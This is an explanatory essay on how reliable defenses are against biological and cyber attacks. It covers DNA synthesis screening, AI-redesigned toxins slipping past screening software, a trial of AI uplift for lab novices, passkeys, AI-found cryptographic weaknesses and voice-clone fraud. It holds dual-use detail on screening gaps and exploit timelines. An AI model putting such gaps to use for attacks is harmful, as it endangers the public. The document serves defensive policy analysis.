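The new US policy requires benchtop machines bought with federal research money to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. This is feasible even for machines kept offline, according to IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers*. But the rule applies only to new machines, just as the rule on secondary cockpit barriers applies only to new aircraft. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or replace machines already in laboratories, but they don't have to. In November 2026, nobody in the world seemed to be working full-time on securing these machines,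 according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian 2026).

### Why one unscreened supplier matters so much

DNA screening is close to the weakest-link model described earlier, with suppliers in place of targets. Nobody examines the DNA again once a supplier has shipped it, and a single order could contribute to a catastrophe. By contrast, a shop that never checks its banknotes loses only the value of the fakes it accepts, and a bank will probably catch any that the shop passes on.

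IFP disputes this weakest-link view, on the grounds that attackers usually can't tell which suppliers screen. Suppose a share c of suppliers screen and catch a share d of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then succeeds with probability

1 − c × d.

IFP aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If c is 0.8 and d is 0.9, 28% of attackers' first orders get through. If half of the attackers who fail try again each time, 44% eventually succeed. An attacker who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen always succeeds.

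These numbers fall well short of near-perfect reliability, but they leave out deterrence. By the condition given earlier, a 72% chance of failure deters anyone for whom failing is at least 40% as bad as succeeding is good. But an attacker loses very little if a supplier only declines the order, so much of the deterrent effect depends on suppliers reporting suspicious customers and police following up.

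IFP's main precedent is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison seems too optimistic. If 2% of cars have transmitters, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one that has one, while a person planning a biological attack might need only a few orders. It may also be hard to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen orders. IFP advises against publishing lists of those suppliers, but American researchers now have to know which suppliers are certified.

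### AI-designed proteins and the screening software

AI tools that design proteins could weaken the sequence check, because a redesigned protein may do the same thing as a natural one without closely resembling it. Microsoft researchers led the best-known test of this problem, *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. They used three openly available design tools to generate 76,080 sequences based on 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Four developers of screening software then ran the sequences through their products.

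At first, some of the products could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, and hundreds of potentially dangerous ones went unflagged. After the developers updated their software during the project, the products detected an average of 97% of the sequences most likely to work, according to the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

"Most likely to work" was a computer prediction, since nobody made the proteins. The 3% that the software missed is not the chance that an attack would succeed, and may include many sequences that would do nothing. In a later laboratory study with harmless proteins, NIST, Microsoft and a synthesis company found that redesigned versions predicted to have the right shape did not necessarily keep their function. The *Science* study also tested software rather than suppliers, so it does not show how many companies installed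 the update or whether their staff would have noticed a suspicious customer.

The same team then tested the updated software on shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four products still performed well without changes, and new versions of the other two improved. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, conclude that even a determined adversary would probably be flagged. They also expect this kind of software to fail if design tools can one day produce working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Screening by predicted function might solve that problem, but no such system is ready for daily use. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins as the easiest case.

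It is hard to say how long current screening software will remain effective. In April 2025, the National Academy of Sciences said AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. Five months later, scientists published the first working AI-generated genomes, for viruses that infect bacteria. *ADAPT*, which recounts this, notes that existing methods could still detect these genomes. Monrad and colleagues warned in November 2026 that many screening procedures may already need further updates because of what AI agents can do.

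### Whether AI replaces laboratory skill

Skill is the other significant obstacle. The best evidence on it comes from a randomized trial run in summer 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading AI models with their biological safety filters turned off.

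| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no significant difference to either result. People with AI tended to get further through the procedures, and a statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

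Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. But even a 2.6-fold increase in the number of capable people would be far smaller than the thousandfold increase considered earlier. The internet group's result is less comforting because five beginners succeeded in two months without AI or a teacher, although they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire anything in secret.

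The trial is also out of date, because its models were more than a year old by late 2026 and newer ones are much more capable. IFP, whose writers' organization helped pay for the trial, thinks it will more likely than not be the last trial of its kind to find no effect. Computer-based tests are quicker to repeat when a new model comes out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for instance, recruited groups of 10 and 47 novices for written and programming tasks. But such tests leave out the manual work at which most of Hong's participants failed.

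### How the defense scores

| Condition | DNA synthesis screening |
|---|---|
| Number of targets | Hundreds of suppliers, and a growing number of benchtop machines |
| Cost of verification | Low for the sequence, higher for the customer |
| Chokepoint | Partial |
| Number of attackers | Apparently very few |
| Visibility of a breach | Low, perhaps until people fall ill |
| Tolerance for false alarms and delay | Moderate |
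| Speed of change in attack methods | Slow so far, but AI could increase it |
| Authority over everyone | Weak: the US policy covers only federally funded buyers |

These entries are judgments, like those in the earlier table. Screening is more like pharmacy checks on medicines than like guarding warheads, since it can make the legal supply safer while some buyers go elsewhere. Its good record so far is probably due more to the scarcity of capable attackers than to the checks, because no known attacker has tested them. Legislation could improve the last row within a few years and reduce the number of suppliers that don't screen. It would have less effect on the number of attackers, which AI could increase.

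### Defenses that can miss some attacks

Defenses that limit the harm after a biological attack don't need anything like 99.999% reliability. Suppose each person infected with a new disease infects three others. The outbreak shrinks if countermeasures prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Three independent measures that each prevent only a third would reduce the three new infections to

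3 × (2/3)³ ≈ 0.89,

which is below one, so the outbreak would die out. A guard who stopped a third of intruders would be useless at a nuclear weapons store.

Early detection helps because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, detecting the disease twelve days sooner leaves an eighth as many cases to contain. AI may help too. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* describes designed proteins that capture a biological agent so a test can detect it, and others that could become treatments.

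Vaccines can be very effective but arrive late. The COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Ventilation and air filters don't have to be designed for a particular pathogen, so they could work from the first day of an outbreak if they were already installed. They would also reduce ordinary respiratory infections, which gives building owners a reason to pay for them even if there is never an attack. But they do little against diseases that don't spread through the air. None of the arithmetic above applies to toxins, because they don't spread from person to person.

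Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, also quoted by Wang, considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. IFP agrees that such defenses are the long-term solution. It expects that the ability to make pathogens could spread years before those defenses are ready, and it values screening mainly as a way to delay misuse until then.

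## Computer security: login keys, encryption and software flaws under AI-enabled attack

A biological attack takes materials and a laboratory, but an attack on a computer takes little more than another computer. An attacker loses almost nothing by failing, so deterrence adds little. There are billions of targets, belonging to millions of owners. Even so, login keys and encryption have come close to perfection, though ordinary software never has. Like banknotes, they protect a vast number of items with a few designs that are easy to check and hard to forge.

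### How a passkey defeats a fake website

A password is a secret that a person types into a website, so it is just as useful to a criminal who gets the person to type it into a fake site. This is phishing. A passkey avoids the problem because the website never receives a secret. When someone registers, their phone, computer or security key (a small device made for the purpose) generates two linked numbers. The device keeps the private key and sends the website the public key. A login then has four steps:

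1. The website sends a random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site it is connected to.
3. If the device holds a key for that address and the user approves, it signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
4. The website checks the signature with the public key.

A fake site has a different address, so the device has no key for it and signs nothing. An attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier login because the challenge changes every time. Someone who breaks into the website and copies its records gets only public keys, which can check signatures but not make them.

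People checking banknotes miss many fakes, partly because fakes are so rare. With a passkey, the user doesn't have to spot a fake site, because the browser and the device check the site's address at every login.

### What Google measured

*New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes a year-long study that Google and two universities conducted on account hijacking. The study covered 350,000 hijacking attempts and 1.2 million users, according to *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers* (Thubron). Google asked for extra proof of identity when a login looked suspicious, and the researchers measured how often each kind of proof stopped the attacker. The last row of the table comes from *Google Preaches Importance Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers* (HotHardware).

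| Extra proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as the last login location | Effective | As low as 10% | Also weak |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows that a single stopping rate can't describe a defense, because the rate depends on the attacker. Text message codes stopped every bot but missed about a quarter of the attacks by people targeting a particular victim. Some of those attackers worked for hire, charged around $750 per account and kept trying for a month or more.

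The 100% for security keys means no user who relied only on keys fell for targeted phishing during the study. Thomas and Moscicki do not say how many of these users were attacked. If there were 50 independent attempts, the true stopping rate could be as low as 94%. These users had also chosen the strongest protection available, so they may have been more careful than others.

Google's staff provide a larger sample. The company has required security keys since early 2017, and it later said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account phished, according to Thubron's *Google says none of its employees have been phished*. If each employee had faced just one serious attempt, the 95% upper bound on the breach probability would be 3/85,000, or about one in 28,000, which is a stopping rate above 99.996%. Outsiders don't know the real number of attempts, and Google said only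 that there were "no reported or confirmed" takeovers, so some may have gone unnoticed. But criminals phish large companies constantly, so this record is much stronger evidence than the absence of nuclear thefts.

### The way back into a locked account

Passkeys have since spread to the public. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, said in December 2024 that more than 15 billion accounts could use them, although many account holders had not set one up. Some organizations now require them. In July 2026 OpenAI began requiring hardware-backed passkeys from members of its Trusted Access for Cyber program, according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* (Chong, 2026), published by a company that sells such keys.

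The main remaining weakness is account recovery. People lose their devices, so most services offer another way in, such as a text message or a call to a help desk. Suppose a passkey fails to stop one attack in 100,000 and the recovery process stops 76%, the rate for text messages in Google's study. An attacker who can choose will target recovery, so the account's defenses will stop only 76% of attacks. Google's employees could get a replacement key from a department that knew who they were, but a free email service doesn't know its users in that way.

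Removing the weaker route would lock out many genuine owners. In one Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked for it, and 34% could not remember their secondary email address. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that only one user in a million faces attackers for hire. If Google had demanded a phone from a million users to protect that one, about 380,000 would have failed the check, at least until they got back to a familiar device. Low tolerance for false alarms is therefore as much of a problem here as at a pharmacy counter.

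A passkey also protects only the login. It does little for someone whose computer is already under an attacker's control.

### Checking a signature and forging one

Passkeys work because anyone with the public key can check a signature cheaply, but only the holder of the private key can make one. Many of them use a mathematical object called P-256, one particular elliptic curve. Such a curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point

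Q = d × G,

where G is a fixed starting point, added to itself d times. For P-256, d has up to 256 binary digits. By repeated doubling, a computer can get from d to Q in about 500 additions or fewer. Getting from Q back to d takes about 2^128 steps with the best published methods. A million machines that each performed a billion steps a second would need around 10 quadrillion years.

A digital signature can be verified far more reliably than any banknote. A cashier who rarely rejects genuine notes must let most fakes through, but a signature check accepts every valid signature and has a negligible chance of accepting a guessed one. Encryption gives a key holder the same advantage. They can read a message in a fraction of a second, while an outsider would have to search for the key for longer than the universe has existed.

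### How encrypted systems have failed

Until recently, attackers seldom had reason to attack the mathematics of encryption, because they could get around it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recalls Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption software. It let attackers read a server's memory, including its keys and passwords. The bug was in the program around the encryption, which was itself sound. Human error is an even bigger problem, causing most data breaches according to IBM, as cited by Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

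The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggest that even the US National Security Agency (NSA), a leading spy agency, often worked this way. Soghoian notes that the documents revealed a lot about how the NSA obtained unencrypted traffic, hacked computers and put backdoors into standards, but very little about codebreaking.

The lack of any publicly known break is weak evidence that the mathematics held. A spy agency that breaks a code has good reason to hide it, and the victim can't tell that someone has read a copied message. Soghoian points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, although the NSA has employed many mathematicians since. As with nuclear weapons, outsiders know of no breach and can't count the attempts, but with encryption they might not learn of a successful attempt either.

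### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

On December 5, 2026, the two companies announced that their unreleased models had helped find mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The table combines their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) with British officials' remarks from *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

| Question | What is public |
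|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at the two companies, separately, "in recent months" |
| Where are they? | In the underlying mathematics, where they have always existed |
| Which algorithms have them? | Withheld |
| How much weaker are those algorithms? | Withheld |
| How did the models find them? | Withheld, along with the exact dates |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | British officials declined to answer |
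| Is there an immediate threat to the public? | No, according to both companies and both governments |
| Are the newer "post-quantum" standards affected? | No, according to the companies |

The post-quantum standards are algorithms designed to withstand attack by a future quantum computer, which could break most of today's public-key cryptography. Both companies will move their own systems to these algorithms by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

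Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery through classified channels and called it new and valid. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has disclosed whether the weaknesses break any standard completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind it.

Press reports at first confused this discovery with work Anthropic published on November 30 on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers found the lattice work interesting but no threat to anything in use. The companies said in their statement that the two are unrelated.

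### Clues about one curve

Many observers suspect the elliptic curve P-256. On December 2, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to look for unapproved algorithms, including elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, according to guidance quoted in Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026). The next day, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys that belong to certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reported that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though cryptographers call an algorithm broken if any attack on it takes less effort than expected, even if the attack is impractical.

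None of this is confirmation. Garrett explains that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not mean that it is insecure. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as weak. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA, an older family of algorithms, is also affected.

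The threat from any weakness depends heavily on its size. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) cites an outside analyst's speculation that an attack on a 256-bit curve might now take between 2^64 and 2^85 steps. The million machines imagined above would need between about five hours and about 1,200 years to complete it. A government could use an attack at the lower end of that range to forge the most valuable signatures in the world, while one at the upper end would hardly matter.

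Chrome blocked P-256 for certificate authorities but not everywhere, which weakly suggests that the attack is expensive. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, reasons that Chrome singled out these authorities because one of their keys can be used to certify any website, which makes it worth a costly attack. Hurst would have expected Chrome to block P-256 everywhere if the attack were cheap. The NCSC's chief technology officer also doubted that criminals could exploit the discovery.

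### A common cause across billions of targets

A weakness in P-256 would affect many systems at once. Hurst found that P-256 is used by 16 of the 19 root keys that anchor signed caller ID in the United States and 21 of the 24 current root keys for mobile driver's licenses. About a quarter of the web's certificates depend on an authority that uses it. Security keys commonly use it too, so the two near-perfect defenses described above would share the weakness.

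A flaw like this may not show up in a defense's record. Suppose each of a billion accounts has a one-in-a-million chance of being breached each year. If the breaches are independent, there will be about a thousand a year. If they can come only from a flaw that exposes every account at once, the average is still a thousand a year, but about one year in a million has a billion breaches and the rest have none. Twenty years without a breach would be practically impossible in the first case and almost certain in the second.

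Much therefore depends on how quickly owners can replace the algorithm. The web can do this quickly for the same reasons that a central bank can replace its notes. A few browser makers decide which authorities to trust, most certificates expire within 90 days, and every browser already accepts the alternatives. According to Hurst, over 99% of the affected certificates will expire before Chrome's deadline, which Google announced only about fifteen weeks in advance.

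Other systems lack one or more of these advantages. The caller ID roots that use P-256 are valid until 2035 or later, and every phone carrier would have to be able to check a new kind of signature before any could rely on it. Owners of existing YubiKeys, a common brand of security key, can't update them and would have to buy new ones to get post-quantum protection. A post-quantum signature can also take 3,309 bytes instead of 64, which is a burden for a small device. The password manager 1Password added support for post-quantum passkeys in October 2026, partly to encourage websites to accept them (Belfiore, 2026, *1Password rend ses clés d'accès parées pour les attaques post-quantiques*).

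Replacement also comes too late for some secrets. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and nobody can withdraw a message that someone else has recorded. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, which protects future messages but not old ones.

Google recommends that websites combine the old and new methods when they set up an encrypted connection, so that an attacker has to break both. This follows Jones's advice on redundancy, but it helps less if both methods can fail together. An AI model that is very good at mathematics could break both, even though they share no mathematics. Anthropic said its lattice research had left it "somewhat less confident" in the new standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

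AI has at least sped up the search for weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. With the lattice work and the December disclosure, there have been four results in about five months. One condition the near-perfect defenses shared was that attack methods changed slowly, and this may be becoming less true of cryptography.

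The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that a pause in American research would not stop anyone else. The history of cryptography supports them, because people trust an algorithm only after many experts have failed to break it. But because the companies keep secret which algorithms are weak, system owners can't tell what to replace first, and Soghoian worries that a panicked migration could itself take important systems down.

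### Flaws found faster than owners can patch

Most attackers will never need a mathematical breakthrough, because ordinary software has so many mistakes. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software without human help. Mythos Preview was one of the models behind the jump in attack ability that AISI recorded in April 2026. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would have access to the strongest of those abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

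Officials and companies expect attackers to have similar tools soon. A joint statement by intelligence agencies in June, quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, put the timeline at months, not years. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar warning to hospitals, water plants and other organizations (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Although some of these companies sell AI tools for defense, the short lag of open-weight models makes the forecast plausible.

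A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to all its customers, but each one still has to install it. Attackers were already moving faster than customers before the latest AI models appeared. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates intrusions, found that the average time attackers took to exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

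If owners install a patch at a steady rate and half have done so after h days, the share still exposed after t days is

2^(−t/h).

With h at 55 days, about 94% of systems are still exposed on the fifth day. If owners patched ten times faster, 53% would still be exposed. To reduce that to 1%, half of all owners would have to install the patch within 18 hours. AI makes this harder if it shortens t, and attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw.

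Sometimes t is zero or less. When the NCSC urged British organizations to fix flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a widely used networking product, attackers were already exploiting two of them (NCSC's *Exploitation of vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and Citrix NetScaler Gateway*).

Owners have good reasons to delay updates. A hospital may have to test an update before installing it on life-support equipment, and some old products no longer get updates. Organizations also run a lot of software. If one uses 200 products, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it to a usable flaw in a given month, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. Good backups and separated networks can contain the damage, but this level of exposure rules out near-perfect protection for any single computer.

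### Whether defenders can get there first

There is a case for optimism because defenders can use the same tools, often before attackers have them. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the August letter calls this a "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. A developer can also search its own source code and is allowed to run as many tests as it likes.

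In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching by both sides eventually favors the defender if the supply of flaws is finite. But the model counts a flaw as fixed when the defender finds it, when in practice it should count only once the owner has installed the fix. A cloud company that can update all its servers overnight may therefore benefit from AI long before a small hospital does. The NCSC has told organizations to prepare for a wave of patches for "decades of technical debt" (NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*). Until owners catch up, the patches may make them less safe by revealing flaws faster than they can install the fixes.

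Developers can also try to get rid of the flaws altogether. One way is to prove mathematically that a program does what its specification says. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core whose proof, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, proving a web browser correct would take too much work to be practical. AI models now write long computer-checked proofs, so the human labor required should fall a great deal.

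A proof helps security only if it proves the right statement. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes this point about AI-generated proofs in cryptography, where a human expert is often needed to judge whether a theorem states the right property. A proof that a program computes P-256 signatures correctly would not help if P-256 itself were weak, and it would not normally cover leaks from the hardware. In 2024, a weakness of that second kind in an Infineon chip led to the replacement of affected YubiKeys.

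Another method is to rewrite old programs in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which by default prevents a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't. Heartbleed was a memory error of this kind. Google reported in 2024 that such errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its engineers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. These languages don't prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as a program letting the wrong person see a file.

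Rewriting most large programs used to be too slow and expensive. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex (2026). GitHub's AI bill was about $120,000, or some 15 cents a line. At that price, rewriting the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would cost $6 million, not counting the engineers or the testing.

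These projects show that cost is no longer the main obstacle, but not how many flaws the new versions contain. New code usually has some, which contradicts the model's assumption that nobody adds any. A rewritten program also protects only those who install it. Near-perfect software is therefore most likely in small, critical components that a single company can prove correct and update everywhere, such as the part of a phone that stores its keys. It is least likely in old equipment at organizations with no staff to replace it.

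### Cloned voices and faces

A passkey proves that a device holds the right key, but people still approve many payments because they recognize a colleague's voice or face, both of which AI can imitate. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the apparent chief financial officer, were fakes. The employee had doubted the original message until the call.

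People are poor at detecting such fakes. In a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues, 529 listeners recognized 73% of artificial speech clips, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In 2025, Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time and correctly identified AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. Both experiments used recordings, and the technology has improved since. In a live conversation, the listener can ask questions, but the caller can also pressure them.

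Detecting fake calls by ear is even less useful when they are rare, as with counterfeit banknotes. If one call in 10,000 is fake, a listener who catches 73% of fakes but also doubts one in ten genuine callers would doubt about 1,370 genuine callers for every fake caught.

Calling back works better because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. An employee who gets an unusual payment request hangs up and calls the person on a number the company already had. An impostor would then need to control that number or have help from an insider. Waterlow lacked this separation of duties. A call takes only a few minutes, so a company can require one for every large transfer to a new account, even when nobody is suspicious. The rule has to apply to senior managers too, because an impostor posing as an executive will claim to be in a hurry and ask for an exception.

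A signed message makes the check even easier, because the recipient's device verifies it automatically. American phone carriers already sign caller ID, but the signature confirms only the number, so an impostor calling from their own number could pass the check. The recipient can verify a person only if the two sides exchanged keys beforehand and the sender still controls their device. Companies can arrange this for their staff. It is harder for a grandparent who gets a call from a stranger's phone, supposedly from a grandchild in trouble, but the grandparent can easily hang up and call the grandchild's usual number.
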